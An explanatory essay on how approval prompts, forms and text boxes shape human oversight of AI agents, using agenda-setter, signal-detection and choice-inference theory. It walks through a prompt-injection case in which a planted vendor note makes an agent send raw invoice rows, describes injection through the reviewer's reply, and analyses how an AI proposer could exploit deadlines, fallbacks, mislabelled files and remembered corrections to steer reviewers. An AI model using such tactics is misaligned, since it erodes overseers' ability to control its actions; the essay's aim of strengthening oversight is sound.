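# How review interfaces shape what human overseers of AI can decide

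## What a review screen asks of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts monitoring and intervening, describes oversight as deliberate, and notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. People do much of this work on a screen. A radiologist signs or amends a report that software drafted. An office worker decides whether an AI agent may send a message. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email and files and work through many steps alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined pause during a task to ask for the user's approval.

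A reviewer can respond to a screen without giving a useful judgment. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts oversight as meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions. Otherwise, it considers the oversight a formality or a symbolic gesture. Such a formality is often called rubber-stamping, which means approving something without making a judgment that could have come out differently. Whether a reviewer rubber-stamps depends partly on the reviewer and partly on the screen.

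### One request in three formats

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides a good running example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note with instructions planted in it and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a spreadsheet file, report.csv. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The file's contents break the user's rule, but the rest of the request looks normal because the user permits the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

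Suppose an agent asks to send a file to an auditor, and the reviewer gets a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs. The prompt has two buttons, Approve and Reject, which is the smallest possible menu (a fixed set of answers from which the reviewer must choose). The reviewer can decide whether this file goes to the auditor now, but can't say that the recipient is right and the file wrong, or ask the agent to send the totals instead. The reviewer also may not know the rejection outcome, meaning what happens after a no. The auditor might get nothing today, or the agent might try again with another file. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, a denial goes back to the agent as a message it can reason about, so after a bare "no" the agent has to guess at the objection.

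Besides "allow" and "deny", real menus often have a third button that remembers the user's choice, typically labeled "always allow". This was the most common arrangement that Wang and colleagues found in agent products. In the auditor's case, someone who clicks it may have approved files that do not exist yet.

A structured form replaces the buttons with fields that take limited values. Here it might have a problem type (wrong recipient, wrong content, wrong time), a severity from low to high, and a correction, with a list of other files to attach. The reviewer can now mark the content as wrong, rate the problem as severe, and swap in the totals the user wanted. But the reviewer can report only the kinds of problems the form's designer foresaw. A reviewer who suspects that the vendor's note has hijacked the agent has no option for that and picks "wrong content" as the closest one, so the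 records show a suspected attack as an ordinary mistake.

If the same reviewer has an open text box, they can write, "Send only the totals, and do nothing more until someone has looked at that vendor's note." This is free-form feedback, which is an answer in the reviewer's own words or a direct edit of the AI's output. It can express almost any decision, but the reviewer has to think of the objection unprompted and put it into words. Some system, usually the AI itself, then has to interpret those words correctly.

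The formats overlap. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers a menu of approve, edit and reject, but choosing "edit" gives the reviewer a small form for changing the action's details before it runs. Wang and colleagues also list products, including the coding agent Devin, that let reviewers attach comments to an approval.

### What reaches the reviewer and what the answer carries back

All three formats fail in the auditor's case if the screen shows only a file name. A reviewer who cannot see the raw rows has no reason to object, even with a larger text box. It therefore helps to distinguish between the channel to the reviewer, which is everything the reviewer sees before answering, and the channel from the reviewer, which is everything the answer can carry back into the system. Gaube and colleagues draw much the same distinction between monitoring and intervening.

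Hossain and colleagues varied only what the review screen showed. Their 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, always to approve or deny a request, and half of the requests broke the user's rules. Approvals of these forbidden requests fell as the screen gave more information. Participants approved 66 of 120 when they saw a short description of the action, 52 when the screen added the exact details, and 39 when it included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. A fourth screen presented the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of the consequence (the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass them to the auditor), and approvals fell to 29. This last decrease is the least certain, because the difference after statistical adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

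Wang and colleagues report that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and some show little more than "Allow this action?"

Reviewers can sometimes send an agent more than an approval or rejection. *AgentClick* (2026) is a review tool in which people edit an agent's draft email or plan in a browser. The agent can keep their corrections in memory for later sessions, so one answer may govern many future cases. Free text also allows an attack that a Reject button does not. If the reviewer copies the vendor's note into the text box to ask what it means, the instructions planted in the note return to the agent under the reviewer's name. In this attack, called injection through the reviewer, untrusted content reaches an AI system inside a person's answer and so gains that person's authority.

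A good reviewer needs more than good channels. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The person needs enough knowledge to recognise a risk and the means to act on it, which are roughly what the two channels supply. They also need self-control, which fatigue can destroy, and the motivation to do the job properly.

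### Automation bias and choice architecture

Even a reviewer who has the evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt as these pilots did, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

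Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is within reach. In the strong form, the person looks at that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A reviewer who approves report.csv without opening it shows the weak form. One who opens it, sees the invoice rows and still approves it because the agent labelled the file "summary" shows the strong form. On their account, automation bias requires that contrary evidence be available, so a mistaken approval doesn't count if the screen offers no way to open the file. They would also exclude an operator whose workload makes checking impossible, so a bad approval does not always reflect a bias in the reviewer.

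Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report from earlier reviews that people are more likely to trust a system too much as verification becomes more complex. Researchers have also documented the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which people override a system that outperforms them, often after seeing it make a mistake.

The other influence is choice architecture, which is how a screen presents the options, including their number, order and wording, the default, and the effort each one takes. In *Choice Architecture* (2014), Thaler, Sunstein and Balz use "choice architect" for the person who creates the environment in which others decide. On a review screen, part of that role belongs to the proposer, meaning whoever writes the options, and the proposer may be the AI under review.

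Every layout has this influence. Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) point out in *Beyond nudges* that every presentation has a default, even if it is only what happens when nobody chooses, and that people pick an option more often when it is the default. In the auditor's case, somebody has to decide whether the file goes out or stays put if the reviewer is at lunch, and whether Reject takes one click or a written reason. A longer list of options is more likely to contain the answer a person wants, but takes more effort to read. Johnson and colleagues suggest four or five good options as a starting point. Their evidence comes mostly from consumers choosing things like pensions and insurance, so the figure is at best a rough guide for a reviewer with a queue of permission prompts.

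### Three rates, and why approval alone proves little

The easiest number to collect about a reviewer is the approval rate, the share of all requests, good or bad, that the person approves. A coding agent's log of clicks is enough to compute it. Two other rates are better measures of review quality. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good ones the reviewer rejects or changes.

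Take 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are fine. Two reviewers each reject 30.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests rejected, of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |
| Good requests rejected, of 980 | 12 | 29 |
| False rejection rate | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 2 | 19 |

Reviewer A is doing the job, but Reviewer B is close to useless, since a machine that rejected 30 requests at random would catch 0.6 dangerous ones on average. A reader cannot tell the two apart by approval rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, more than either of them, so a high approval rate alone neither proves rubber-stamping nor rules it out. A low rate doesn't prove careful review either. Someone who rejected half the requests by coin toss would catch about 10 of the 20 dangerous ones while blocking 490 harmless ones.

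Agreeing with a machine can also be the right policy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, finds that a general tendency to accept its advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

To measure the catch rate, somebody must know which requests were bad. Organisations can arrange this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. They need many of them, because with only 20, each one caught or missed moves the catch rate by five percentage points.

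### Sensitivity and threshold

Reviewer B could reach a higher catch rate either by getting better at telling bad requests from good ones or by rejecting more requests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, distinguishes the reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell good requests from bad, from the reviewer's threshold, the amount of evidence of trouble needed before rejecting a request. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

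Both follow from the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Write z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Then:

sensitivity d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

threshold c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

A reviewer with a higher threshold, c, is less inclined to reject requests. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of about 3.5 and a threshold of about 0.5; reviewer B's are about 0.2 and 1.8. If a manager told B to be stricter and B started rejecting half of all good requests, with sensitivity unchanged, B would catch about 12 of the 20 dangerous requests but also reject 490 good ones. B cannot match A just by being stricter, because something has to make the dangerous requests look different from the others, such as a screen that shows the invoice rows.

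An interface can change either quantity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. When an AI that was right 70% of the time recommended an answer, participants needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked without AI. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. A version of the screen that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation left the threshold about the same. However, the task was a word puzzle, and deciding that a theme is present is quite different from refusing a dangerous request.

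Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a fuller screen made people both better at telling what to reject and readier to reject. Between the barest screen and the fullest, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, but false rejections also rose, from 8% to 14%. Based on the pooled counts, sensitivity increased from roughly 1.3 to 1.8, while the threshold for rejecting fell from about 0.75 to 0.2.

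Adding material to the screen can shift a reviewer's threshold for rejecting a recommendation without helping them detect more errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI models as overseers of another AI's recommendations, and attached accounts of varying length of how that AI had supposedly checked its work. The overseers caught nearly every error however long the account was, because the evidence against the wrong answers was always in view. But in the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. Human reviewers may well react differently.

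Where should the threshold sit? That depends on how common bad requests are and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified form reads:

evidence needed = (share of good requests ÷ share of bad requests) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss)

"Evidence needed" is how many times likelier the signs on the screen must be for a bad request than for a good one before the reviewer should reject it. With 980 good requests to 20 bad, and both kinds of mistake equally harmful, it is 49, and a sensible reviewer approves nearly everything. If a leaked invoice file does 490 times as much harm as a needless delay, it falls to 0.1, and the same reviewer, with the same ability to tell good requests from bad, should reject even when the signs point moderately towards a harmless request.

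### Three tests for a format

The first test of a menu, form or text box is whether it gets attentive judgment from the reviewer, meaning an answer that depends on the case. The best measure of this is the catch rate and the false rejection rate together.

Expressiveness concerns the choice set, which is all the answers a format allows. A reviewer may study report.csv carefully and conclude that the auditor should get only the totals, but cannot give that answer if the screen offers only Approve and Reject.

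The remaining test is resistance to manipulation and injection, both in the request shown to the reviewer and in the reply sent back. An agent, or an attacker behind it, can mislead the reviewer through the description of the request, and limiting the reply to two buttons doesn't protect against a file that the agent has falsely labelled "summary". The choice of format matters more for the reply. A click carries almost nothing that an attacker could use, while a form can carry whatever its fields allow and a text box can carry the vendor's entire note.

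## Theory of who sets the options

A reviewer can choose only among the answers offered, so whoever writes those answers has some power over the decision. Economists and political scientists have studied this power since the 1970s, mostly in referendums, legislatures and firms. Their models are about people, but the situations they describe resemble a review screen, where one party drafts a proposal and another can respond only in the ways the rules allow.

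### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (1978). They had local budget referendums in mind, where a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, a fallback budget takes effect, perhaps last year's or zero. The official who makes the proposal is the agenda setter, hence the name "setter model".

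The assumptions are strong. The setter wants the largest possible budget, knows what every voter prefers, and makes a single offer that no one else can compete with. Each voter has a favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are above or below it. The law sets the fallback, so the setter cannot change it.

With one reviewer in place of an electorate, the model can be drawn on a line. Suppose a coding agent proposes changes to a program, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 10 (a complete rewrite). The agent's ideal is 10, and the reviewer's is 4, a modest repair. The reviewer judges every result by its distance from 4. If the reviewer rejects the proposal, the rejection outcome is 0, which is four points from the reviewer's ideal.

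The reviewer will therefore accept anything up to 8, which is also four steps away. The agent knows this and offers 8. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter says yes when both outcomes are equally good; a nervous agent could offer 7.9.) In general:

best offer = the smaller of the proposer's ideal and (2 × reviewer's ideal − rejection outcome)

The formula holds whenever the rejection outcome lies below the reviewer's ideal. The reviewer approves 8 and ends up as well off as after a refusal. The right to refuse keeps the agent from taking 10, but the reviewer gets none of the gain from repairing the program.

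This reviewer understands the proposal and would have rejected 8.5, so they are not rubber-stamping. Their approval rate is still 100%, because a setter who knows the reviewer's limit never proposes anything beyond it. Reading more carefully would not help the reviewer.

### Changing the options or the fallback

The same line shows what other screens would do.

| What the reviewer can do | Rejection outcome | Result | Distance from the reviewer's ideal |
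|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject one offer | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Choose from 8 and 9, or reject | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Choose from 5, 8 and 9, or reject | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Edit the proposal freely | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Approve or reject, with a better fallback | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Approve or reject, with a deadline | −2 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose the reviewer's ideal is 4 and the closest option on the menu is 8. Adding 9 doesn't help the reviewer, because it is further from 4 than 8 is, but adding 5 helps a great deal. A longer menu helps only if it adds an option closer to the reviewer's ideal, and a proposer who writes the menu and knows that ideal has no reason to include one.

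Free editing gives the reviewer 4 only if editing takes no effort. If writing a correction is as unpleasant to the reviewer as an outcome one step away from 4, the agent can offer 5 and count on the reviewer to let it stand. If writing a correction is as unpleasant as an outcome four or more steps away, the agent can go back to offering 8, and the text box makes no difference.

In the last row, a deadline makes refusal worse. Suppose the team must ship today and, without the agent's changes, has to remove an existing feature, which the reviewer counts as −2. Even a full rewrite is then no worse for the reviewer than refusing, so the agent gets 10, just as it would if the reviewer had no veto.

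Romer and Rosenthal treat this effect of the fallback as their central result. In one of their examples, voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the highway department can get approved. They also warned about zero-base budgeting, a reform that would restart a programme's funding from zero at each review. An agency whose work nobody wants to lose could use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger one, although the reform's supporters hoped it would cut waste.

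A designer can use the same logic to help the reviewer. If a refusal led to a small, safe repair at 3, the reviewer would approve nothing above 5. That is as good for the reviewer as adding 5 to the menu, and nobody has to persuade the agent to write that option.

In the original model, the setter has no influence over the fallback. An AI agent might have some, because it can affect when it asks for approval and how much work it has done by then. If a reviewer refuses the last step of a database migration, the result may be worse than if the migration had never started.

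### When the proposer does not know what the reviewer wants

The agent could offer 8 only because it knew that the reviewer wanted 4. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) drops the assumption that the proposer knows what the reviewer wants, and lets the proposer offer a menu of options.

An example shows why even a selfish agent might offer more than one option. Suppose the agent wants the highest result it can get. Half of all reviewers want 2 and half want 8, and the agent cannot tell them apart. If it offers only 10, the first group refuses, which leaves their result at 0, and the average is 5. If it offers only 4, everyone accepts and the average is 4. If it offers both 4 and 10, the first group takes 4, the second takes 10, and the average is 7.

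When reviewers' ideals are spread along the whole line, the proposer's best menu is often a range from some minimum up to the proposer's ideal. On a screen, this would be a structured form with a number field and a lower limit. Kartik and colleagues call this menu "full delegation" when the lower limit is the status quo, which is 0 on this line, so a reviewer who wants 4 picks 4.

Full delegation is the proposer's best choice if larger ideals are steadily rarer than smaller ones. Suppose the proposer removes every option between 2 and 6. A reviewer who wants 3 will then choose 2, and one who wants 5 will choose 6. If reviewers who want 3 are more common, the proposer loses on average. A proposer who is risk-averse enough will also offer the full range, for fear of a veto.

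At the other extreme, the proposer offers only 10. This can be the proposer's best choice when larger ideals are more common and the proposer cares only about the average result. The reviewer who wants 4 then refuses and gets 0.

For menus that are ranges, Kartik and colleagues find that the proposer allows less choice when it expects the reviewer to agree with it, because a veto seems less likely. The proposer's uncertainty about what the reviewer will accept therefore protects the reviewer. Agents that remember past corrections, as the review tool AgentClick lets them do, may have less of this uncertainty. A record of what a reviewer accepts helps an agent that shares the reviewer's aims to offer 4, but an agent with other aims could use it to find 8.

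Agents can also try again after a refusal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) models a proposer who can keep making offers until the reviewer accepts one. The reviewer may then benefit from refusing, since a better offer can follow. In one equilibrium, the proposer concedes so quickly that most reviewers get roughly what they want.

Under some conditions there is another equilibrium, in which the agent learns from the refusal and exploits it. Suppose the reviewer wants either 4 or 6, and the agent thinks 6 is much more likely. The agent first offers about 2. A reviewer who wants 4 accepts, because the next offer will be 10, which is worse for them than nothing. A reviewer who wants 6 refuses, because 10 is as close to 6 as 2 is. The agent learns from the refusal that the reviewer wants 6, and from then on it offers only 10. Both kinds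 of equilibrium can exist, so the theory does not settle whether "reject and try again" helps the reviewer.

### Formal and real authority

In the setter model, the reviewer understands every option. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a superior who may not understand them all. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

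In their model a subordinate recommends a project and the superior can overrule the choice. Each may or may not have found out what the possible projects would bring. A superior who has found out picks the best one. A superior who has not approves the recommendation, because at least one project would do serious harm and choosing blindly is worse. Leaving aside the cost of checking, the superior can expect:

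E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the value of the superior's favourite project, E is the chance that the superior is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is informed. The share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project is α, so it measures how well their interests match.

If B = 10, α = 0.6, the subordinate is always informed and the superior is informed 10% of the time, the superior's expected payoff is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4. Refusing every proposal they had not understood would reduce it to 1. Rubber-stamping is therefore the sensible policy here, and it leaves the subordinate in real control of 90% of decisions.

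Anything that lowers E moves real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole show this for superiors with too many subordinates and for urgent decisions, where the superior makes only a cursory check. They add that a subordinate whose project does not suit the superior might hold it back until there is little time to examine it, although a late proposal could make the superior suspicious. A deadline can therefore hurt a reviewer in two ways, by making the consequences of refusal worse, as in the setter model, and by leaving less time to check.

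Reviewing after the fact has its own limit. If undoing a project is expensive, the superior will let mistakes stand unless the damage exceeds the cost of reversal.

In a variant of the model, one plausible project would leave the superior worse off than doing nothing, and the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can verify. Even an uninformed superior can then usefully refuse to sign until the subordinate has ruled that project out. To allow this, a review screen needs an option like "not until I have seen the file", because a Reject button alone does not convey that condition. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for organising research with AI, similarly counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

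### AI that writes the options

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to companies that use AI for advice. When an AI system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, it can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. Park adds a third party, the vendor, whose training of the system limits what it will recommend. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a customer can still get by changing the prompt or the workflow.

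Formally, Park starts from how often the system picks each option when the question is neutral. The feasible set contains every pattern of answers within a fixed distance, κ, of that baseline. For a choice between two options, where the system picks its favourite with probability p, reversing its recommendation requires at least:

κ = ½ × ln[1 ÷ (4p(1 − p))]

The requirement is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a strong initial preference is much harder to reverse.

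Park then tested four small models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must advise the firm either to keep producing and monitor the levels or to halt production and find the source. One option in each dilemma fitted values that AI vendors publish, such as safety or honesty, while the other favoured profit or efficiency. Park asked each question 50 times neutrally and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholder demands, a financial crisis and competition. A reversal means that a model favoured the first kind of option when asked neutrally but chose the second more than half the time under pressure.

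| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the vendor-style option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%.

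In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. Training changed whom the model favoured, but the weights it gave the five groups remained about as uneven as before.

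These results support Park's claim that a vendor's training carries value judgements into a customer's decisions. They are weaker evidence about which options a model would leave out if it wrote the list itself, because Park wrote both options in every dilemma and measured only which one the model recommended. No human reviewer took part. The untrained Llama was easy to reverse partly because it had initially chosen the vendor-style option only 58% of the time on average in the ten dilemmas that counted. A one-sentence appeal to shareholder value is also a mild test of what a determined customer could get a model to say. Some of the rigidity may be welcome, as in the contaminated food case.

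### The case for restricting edits

The setter model makes free editing seem best for the reviewer. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, give a reason to restrict it. Committees of the US House of Representatives draft bills, and the full House sometimes considers them under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, rather than an open rule, which allows any amendment. The House chooses its own rules, so it is puzzling that a majority would give up its power to amend.

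The model's explanation is that nobody knows at first what effects a bill will have. The outcome equals the policy plus a random shock between 0 and 1. The committee can spend resources to learn the shock. The House sees that the committee has investigated but not what it found, so it has to guess the shock from the bill.

Under an open rule, a committee whose goals differ from the House's expects the House to use its findings against it. It proposes bills that reveal little, and often decides that investigating is not worth the effort. A closed rule gives the committee more influence over the result and so more reason to investigate. The House loses some control but gets a better-informed bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that this leaves the House better off in a wide range of cases, as long as the two sides' preferences are not extremely far apart and expertise is not too hard to acquire.

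The House's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal. If nobody investigates, the House can only aim for the average, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If an informed committee always got its own way, the loss would be the square of the gap between their ideals, which is smaller than 1/12 whenever the gap is below about 0.29. This rough calculation overstates the contrast, because in the full model the House can still reject a bill under a closed rule and can still learn something under an open one.

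An approve-or-reject screen might be justified where human specialists draft the proposals and would stop investigating if reviewers rewrote everything. The argument seems weaker for an AI agent, because a developer can require the agent to investigate even if the reviewer may edit the result, and no one has to compensate it for the effort.

### How well the models fit

Howard Rosenthal later wrote that the setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model predicts an outcome only once somebody has specified what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what (Rosenthal 1990, *The Setter Model*). For a review screen, the rules are easy to find out, but the setter's aims are much harder. The model also leaves out defaults and the order of options, which shift people's choices in experiments.

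Even an AI proposer with selfish instructions may not behave like Romer and Rosenthal's setter. Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the open model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative made the only offer, and a single no vote sent everyone to a fallback. In one game, the fallback gave the proposer's group 41 points. Another plan would have given it 57 and left all three groups better off, and the setter model predicts that offer. The proposer instead offered a plan that gave its own group 77 but left another group 9 points worse off. That group's representative voted no, so the proposer's group got 41.

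This was the usual pattern. Only 6 of 60 games ended in agreement when the proposer was reminded that its offer needed three yes votes. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. A plan chosen at random would have been acceptable about half the time. The proposer sought too much for itself and was bad at judging what would pass. Since a simple count helped so much, a stronger model could well come closer to the theory. The voters were also models, and each saw exactly what its group would get from an offer, which few human reviewers can see.

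An AI may also have no aim that conflicts with the reviewer's but still make mistakes. An agent might aim for 4, the reviewer's ideal, but sometimes produce 3, 5 or 12. The reviewer approves 3 and 5 but rejects 12, which leaves the program at 0, four steps from the ideal instead of eight. The right to refuse is very valuable in this case, as long as the reviewer can recognise that 12 is an error, and the main danger is that the reviewer misses it. People do reject some of the plans that coding agents propose, which would not happen if every agent were a fully informed setter.

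The reviewer in the model also knows what 4 is and can write it down. Kartik and colleagues note that people with a veto often depend on the proposer for options even when they know their own preferences. A manager may know what sort of person to hire but lack the time or expertise to find candidates. Likewise, a reviewer may sense that a rewrite goes too far but be unable to program the smaller repair. A text box helps if the reviewer can at least describe the repair and the agent carries it out faithfully, but otherwise the reviewer must still choose between 8 and 0.

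A second proposer could help such a reviewer more. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their setter with two candidates competing for votes, who both end up offering what the middle voter wants. Two agents competing for one reviewer's approval should likewise move towards 4, and the reviewer would only have to recognise the better offer. However, two copies of the same model might not compete hard.

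## Theory of how much information passes through the reviewer

The setter model assumes that the agent understands the reviewer's answer perfectly, so a reviewer who writes "4" gets 4. Real systems must infer what a click or a sentence meant. Roboticists have studied this problem closely because a robot can learn from almost anything a person does to it, including switching it off.

### Reading an answer as a choice

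*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each response a person gives as a choice from a set of options. To interpret a response, a robot needs the choice set, which contains every response the person could have given, and a grounding function, which translates each response into robot behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone instead. Switching it off translates into the robot standing still from then on, and leaving it alone translates into the path it was about to take, so the robot can infer that the person would rather it stood still. A Reject button works the same way, except that pressing it translates into whatever happens after a rejection.

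People make mistakes, so the model assumes only that they choose better options more often:

chance of an answer = exp(β × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over the whole choice set

The value of an answer is how much the person likes the behaviour it translates into, and β measures how reliably they choose what they like. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the option they like most. This is the Boltzmann model of choice, which psychologists and economists also use. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to assign higher probability to preferences that would have made the person's answer likely.

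To simplify the arithmetic in the auditor example, suppose that sending the raw invoice rows has a value of −2 to the reviewer and sending nothing has a value of 0. The only uncertainty is whether sending the totals has a value of 2 or −2. The agent initially assigns each possibility a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

| The reviewer's answer | Choice set the agent assumes | Agent's belief that the reviewer wants the totals sent |
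|---|---|---|
| Rejects the file | Approve, reject | 50% |
| Replaces the file with the totals | The original file, the replacement | 66% |
| Replaces the file with the totals | The raw rows, the totals, nothing | 89% |
| Writes "Don't send the raw rows" | That sentence, "Send nothing" | 73% |
| Writes "Don't send the raw rows" | Those two sentences, "Send the totals" | 50% |

When deciding whether to reject, the reviewer compares sending the raw rows with sending nothing. They would reject 88% of the time whatever they thought of the totals, so the agent learns nothing about its open question.

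Replacing the file is a correction. In robotics, a person might correct a moving arm by pushing it aside, and the choice set is every push they could have given it. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more cautious reading, in which the robot concludes only that the new path is better than the old one. These two readings produce the 89% and the 66%. A correction also doesn't specify how far it extends. The grounding function for a robot arm spreads one push smoothly over the rest of the path. An agent that remembers corrections must similarly decide whether the reviewer meant only this email or every email to the auditor.

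An instruction is interpreted as all the behaviour that fits it. "Don't send the raw rows" fits both sending the totals and sending nothing. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water, which it could obey by never moving. A sensible robot would reason that someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The same reasoning raises the agent's confidence that the reviewer wants the totals from 50% to 73%. But if the reviewer might equally have written "Send the totals", not writing it is evidence that they don't want them, and the agent's confidence falls back to 50%.

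The agent knows every option on a menu, but it has to guess what else a reviewer might have typed in a text box. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since an open set of choices lets a person search through options that nobody could list, but the robot may be wrong about what those options were. They add that the person's choice of format is also informative when several are available. A reviewer who had a text box but clicked Reject without comment probably didn't think the request was worth repairing, or was in a hurry.

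### When the reviewer's real answer is missing

The rejection in the table did no harm because the agent accounted for the reviewer having only two buttons. Suppose the agent instead assumes that the reviewer could have chosen the raw rows, the totals or nothing. Its belief that the reviewer wants the totals then falls from 50% to 13%, because it infers that a reviewer who wanted them would have picked them. But the reviewer may have wanted the totals and chosen Reject because it was the best answer the screen allowed.

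Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the expensive one in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues then simulated the problem in four small grid worlds, where a robot had to learn how much a person minded crossing lava and taking a long route. The simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. They measured regret, the value the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Median regret was zero in every condition, so the robot often lost nothing. Average regret was also close to zero when the best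 path was in both sets.

The robot did worse when the best path was in its set but not in the person's. Average regret was 0.23 if the robot's set also included everything the person could have chosen, and 2.06 if the two sets only overlapped, with one case reaching 24.7. The large losses occurred when the person had only bad options and picked the least bad. If that path was the worst one in the robot's set, the robot inferred that the person wanted the opposite of what they did want. In one case, it inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

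Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set. Their evidence comes from simulated people and mostly random choice sets, and the advice fits a menu poorly because the software can record exactly which buttons it showed. If a log records the word "rejected" but not the menu, a developer who later trains an agent on it risks the 13% mistake. However, the software cannot record which buttons the reviewer noticed, which was the problem in the peanuts example.

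They also point out that a robot can detect its error when a person does something its model rules out, and can then fall back on a safe policy. A strict menu prevents this warning because reviewers can only choose the listed answers. Adding an option such as "none of these" would restore it with little downside.

### Counting the bits

Information theory offers a way to compare how much the formats can express. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a format allows n different answers, one answer carries at most log₂ n bits.

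| Answer | Possible answers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 2 | 1 bit |
| Menu of four options | 4 | 2 bits |
| Form with fields of 4, 5 and 2 values | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| One word from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Sixteen words from the same vocabulary | 10,000¹⁶ | 213 bits |

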